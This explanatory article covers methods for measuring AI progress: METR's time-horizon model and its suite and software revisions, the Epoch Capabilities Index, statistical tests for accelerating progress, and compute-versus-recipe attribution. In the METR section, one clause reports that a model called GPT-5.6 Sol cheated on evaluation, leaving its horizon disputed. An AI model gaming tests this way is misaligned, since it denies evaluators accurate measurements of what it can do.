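A ceiling effect is the reverse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a score of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The corrected set has 43 problems, so Astra had about one left to solve. A successor could be far better at mathematics and gain at most 2 percentage points. Switching to log-odds doesn't fix this, because the log-odds of a perfect score are infinite.

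ARC-AGI-3 may not stay useful for long either, since ARC Prize scored Astra at 62.7 percent in its standard harness and 99.9 percent in another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A longer series therefore needs a scale that covers both easy and hard tests.

### METR's time horizon

METR's scale puts tasks of very different difficulty in order by how long they take people. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for an agent's chance of completing a task:

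p = σ[ β × (ln h − ln t) ], where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon and β is a slope that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns log-odds into a probability. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the predicted success rate is 50 percent.

To estimate a horizon, METR works through four steps:

1. It times skilled people on each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts. If it has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time.
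2. It runs the agent several times on each task and scores each run as a pass or a fail.
3. It finds the values of h and β that make those results most likely. Tasks from a family of n similar tasks each get a weight of 1/√n, so that large families don't dominate.
4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate the horizon for any success rate p, which is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours for 50 percent success and about 70 minutes for 80 percent, which implies a slope of roughly 0.6. Halving a task's length therefore adds 0.6 × ln 2, or 0.42, to the log-odds of success, so the model should complete half of 12-hour tasks and about 60 percent of six-hour ones. If a successor had the same slope and twice the horizon, its log-odds would be 0.42 higher on every task. Doubling the horizon from 5 to 10 minutes would thus raise the log-odds by the same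 amount as doubling it from 5 to 10 hours.

In practice each model gets its own slope, so a few failures on short tasks can make a model look more capable on long ones. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the best-fitting curve became steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length. The formula predicted results on unseen task families better when METR made all models share a single slope. A shared slope also makes two versions easier to compare, because only their horizons can differ.

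Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for a machine. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The model's horizon at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes, so on a simple reading of the formula it would have had roughly even odds on each task.

The scale also has an upper limit, because METR's suite contains no task longer than 30 hours and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. For example, METR probably could not have settled GPT-5.6 Sol's disputed horizon with this suite, even if Sol had never cheated.

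### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) infers how hard a benchmark is from the scores of the models that took it, so it doesn't need human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method with this equation:

score(m, b) = σ[ α_b × (C_m − D_b) ]

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The equation has the same form as METR's, with capability replacing the logarithm of the horizon and difficulty replacing the logarithm of human time, except that the slope varies by benchmark rather than by model.

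The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. In this invented example, α is 1 for both benchmarks.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | not tested | 73% | 4 |

The old model scores 50 percent on the easy benchmark, so the two are level, both at 0. The middle model scores 88 percent on that benchmark, which is log-odds of 2, so it is at 2. It scores 27 percent on the hard benchmark, which is log-odds of −1, so the hard benchmark is one unit above it, at 3. The new model scores 73 percent on the hard benchmark, which is log-odds of 1, so it is at 4.

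Our estimate of the distance between the old and new models depends entirely on the middle model's results. If the middle model had run in a poorly suited harness and scored 12 percent on the hard benchmark, we would place the benchmark at 4, and the new model would move up to 5 even though its own results hadn't changed. Running an older model carefully on a new benchmark therefore improves the estimates for later models too. An ablation set provides this kind of link between older and newer models.

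Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models would be poorly connected to the rest. They also had to choose a zero point and a unit, since adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions. The current index, which draws on 41 benchmarks, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI explains that these two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and that every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon.

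The index has limitations that matter for comparing versions. Many of its scores come from outside sources that tested different models in different harnesses. It also reduces each model to one number. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than that number predicts, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Two models from one developer probably share some of these strengths and weaknesses, so using a single number should distort a comparison between them less.

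A new version of a model can improve on average over 41 benchmarks and still get worse at optimising programs for hours at a time, which AutoLab tests. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Qwen 3.6 Plus is 2.2 points above Qwen 3.5 Plus, but it did much worse on AutoLab. MiniMax M2.7 is 0.8 points below M2.5 and did slightly better on AutoLab, though MiniMax's intervals are wide enough for either model to be ahead. Kimi K2.6 beat K2.5 on both measures.

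### OpenAI's models on the index

OpenAI has one of the longest series. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5 at 150.0 in an edition that covers models up to December 2025, and GPT-6 Astra at 167 on its September 2026 page about that model.

| Period | Points gained | Years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 24.2 | 2.4 | 10 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 17 | 1.1 | 16 |

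OpenAI's progress sped up well before GPT-5. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scores 128.3 in the same edition as GPT-4. OpenAI's models gained only about 2 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then about 18 a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The later rate of 16 is no faster. The first row of the table averages the slow year with the fast one, which makes it look as if progress sped up after GPT-5.

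GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. Because of that uncertainty alone, the rate from GPT-4 to GPT-5 could be anywhere from about 7 to 15 points a year.

The rate of progress is even less certain when two versions are released close together. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 six weeks apart, and their scores differ by 1.8 points, or about 16 points a year. If we treat the errors in their scores as independent, the 90 percent interval for that rate runs from about −8 to 40 points a year. A single pair of adjacent versions can show that the newer one is better, but it gives almost no information about the speed of progress.

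A line fitted to many models gives a better estimate of the rate of progress than a pair of versions does. Epoch AI fitted one to 13 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Each set a new record when it came out between September 2024 and June 2026, and ten were from OpenAI. The line rises by 14 points a year. Extended to 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing Astra, it predicts a score of 165.3, with a 90 percent interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 167, slightly above the line and well inside the interval, so its score doesn't suggest that the pace had changed.

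### When the instrument changes

Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as new models and benchmarks arrive, so an old model's score can change without anyone testing it again. GPT-5 is fixed at 150, and GPT-5.2's gain over it was 2.0 points in the edition that ends in December 2025, 3.8 in a mid-2026 edition and 3.3 in September 2026. Researchers should take both scores in a pair from the same edition and say which one it was. The OpenAI series above mixes two editions. GPT-4's score moved by only 0.4 points between them, which barely affects the series' rates, but mixing editions could distort a shorter comparison more.

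METR faced a harder version of this problem when it replaced its task suite in January 2026. The new suite has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the old and new horizons of models tested under both setups.

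| Model | Old horizon, minutes | New horizon, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55 percent when METR switched to the new suite, though the model had not changed. If METR had tested only GPT-5 on the new suite and kept o3's old result, GPT-5's horizon would have seemed 2.3 times as long as o3's. The ratio is 1.5 when both models are tested on the old suite and 1.8 when both are tested on the new one.

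The revision also made the trend steeper, because it lowered the estimated horizons of the oldest models and raised those of most of the recent ones. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. If the new tasks differ in difficulty, as METR suspects, the faster trend is partly due to the change in tasks, and it would be wrong to report it as an acceleration in January 2026.

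METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier series. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness. METR tested two models, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks in the old software before OpenAI withdrew them. It kept the old estimates for the three oldest models, so the full series since 2019 still combines estimates from two test setups.

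To find out how much the software mattered, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. Both models did significantly better in Vivaria on a paired test, while the three Claude models showed no significant difference. METR concludes that the software change explains only a small share of the revisions. This kind of bridging experiment takes less work than repeating a whole series, and it shows which part of the protocol changed the results.

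#### The March 2026 correction

Changing the analysis can also alter a series, even if nobody repeats a run. In March 2026 METR removed a penalty on steep slopes that its curve-fitting software had included by mistake. The penalty had made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier models.

The mistake affected strong models most because they succeed on most of the suite. Few tasks are hard enough to show where their success rate drops to half, so their estimated horizon depends largely on the curve's slope. For example, a hypothetical model that completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks has a 50 percent horizon of 10.1 hours if the slope is 0.60, but 8.4 hours, or 16 percent less, if the slope is 0.65. For weak models, the penalty tended to have the opposite effect and make the horizon too short.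 The mistake therefore exaggerated the gap between old and new models.

METR could correct the figures for every model at once because it had kept the results of its runs. Saved results are enough when only the formula changes, but a change to the tasks or the harness requires running the old models again.

Other reasonable choices would also change the estimates. With different curve shapes, METR got 50 percent horizons up to 35 percent shorter for recent models. Correcting errors in the human times might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent, though METR is very unsure of this. It considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these, often a factor of two in either direction.

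### Testing for acceleration

Researchers usually test whether progress has sped up by fitting one line to the models before some date and another to the models after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. Three analyses of closely related data give different answers.

| Analysis | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, split at April 2024 | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year | 1.95 |
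| Epoch AI, models to December 2025, split at April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, data of September 2026, reasoning models against others | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 |

Ho and colleagues used an earlier version of the scale, on which one unit equals more than 20 of the index's points. Only the third analysis finds that the pace doubled, and it divides the models by type instead of by date, so its two lines overlap in time. For the second analysis, Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio. Progress very probably got faster, but we can't tell from the data whether the pace doubled.

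Developers can run the same kind of test on their own models. Anthropic tests whether progress has sustained a twofold acceleration. The acceleration must be sustained because one unusually good release can bend the trend line for a few months. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* trace Anthropic's use of the index to its risk evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. According to a companion page, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic built its own version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

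A developer has advantages in measuring its own rate of progress. It can keep its old models running after customers lose access, test them on private tasks that never appeared online, and include versions it never released. But outsiders can't check the result. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so Anthropic's numbers aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

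Ho and colleagues examined how well a twofold test works by simulating benchmark scores in which they controlled the true rate of progress. When every model's progress doubled in speed, the method detected the change within two or three months under moderate noise. It also raised many false alarms, reporting an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average in simulations that had none. That rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the series. They recommend treating a positive result as a reason to investigate further. Requiring the faster pace to last should reduce false alarms but would delay the warning.

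The baseline matters as much as the threshold. The pace of 14 points a year is already about twice that of the older models, so a developer that kept comparing itself with 2023 could report a twofold acceleration every year without speeding up any further. Compared with the recent trend, a new doubling would mean 28 points a year. At that pace, new models would rise above Epoch AI's 90 percent prediction interval after about five months.

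### Looking for the cause

Progress may have sped up because developers used more computing power, found better training methods, hired more researchers or had more help from AI, and the trend alone doesn't show which. Epoch AI notes that the 2024 acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. However, its interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. This is only weak evidence that something else contributed, because the two fitted lines have to meet, and a sudden jump in scores in September would make the best meeting point somewhat earlier.

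Older and smaller models can help to separate some of these causes. Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's open LLaMA models, each in four sizes. Within a generation, the sizes shared the same training recipe and differed in how much computation Meta used to train them. The researchers could therefore estimate how much capability comes from extra computation alone:

C = k × ln F + b

F is the amount of training computation, k is the gain from using more of it, and b is the quality of the recipe, including its data. The size comparisons give k, which averaged 0.168. With k fixed, b can be calculated from each leading model's capability and training computation. It rose by about 0.30 units a year. The leading models improved by 0.55 units a year overall, so better recipes would account for a little over half of the progress and extra computation for the rest.

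The estimate is rough. The computation needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 4, 5 or 20 a year, depending on which LLaMA generation supplies k, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50. The method also assumes that a better recipe helps small and large training runs equally.

To learn who or what improved the recipes, a developer needs evidence about the research itself, because even a precise value for b wouldn't show this. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings. The figure describes how the company divides its work, but it doesn't measure how much slower the work would have gone without Claude.

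Epoch AI's public index shows no matching change in slope over those months. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, scores about what it would if scores had risen by a steady 14 points a year since Opus 4.6 in February. That doesn't rule out an effect, because research that Claude led in the summer may only improve later models. A more direct test would randomly assign similar research projects to teams with and without Claude's help and compare how long they take.
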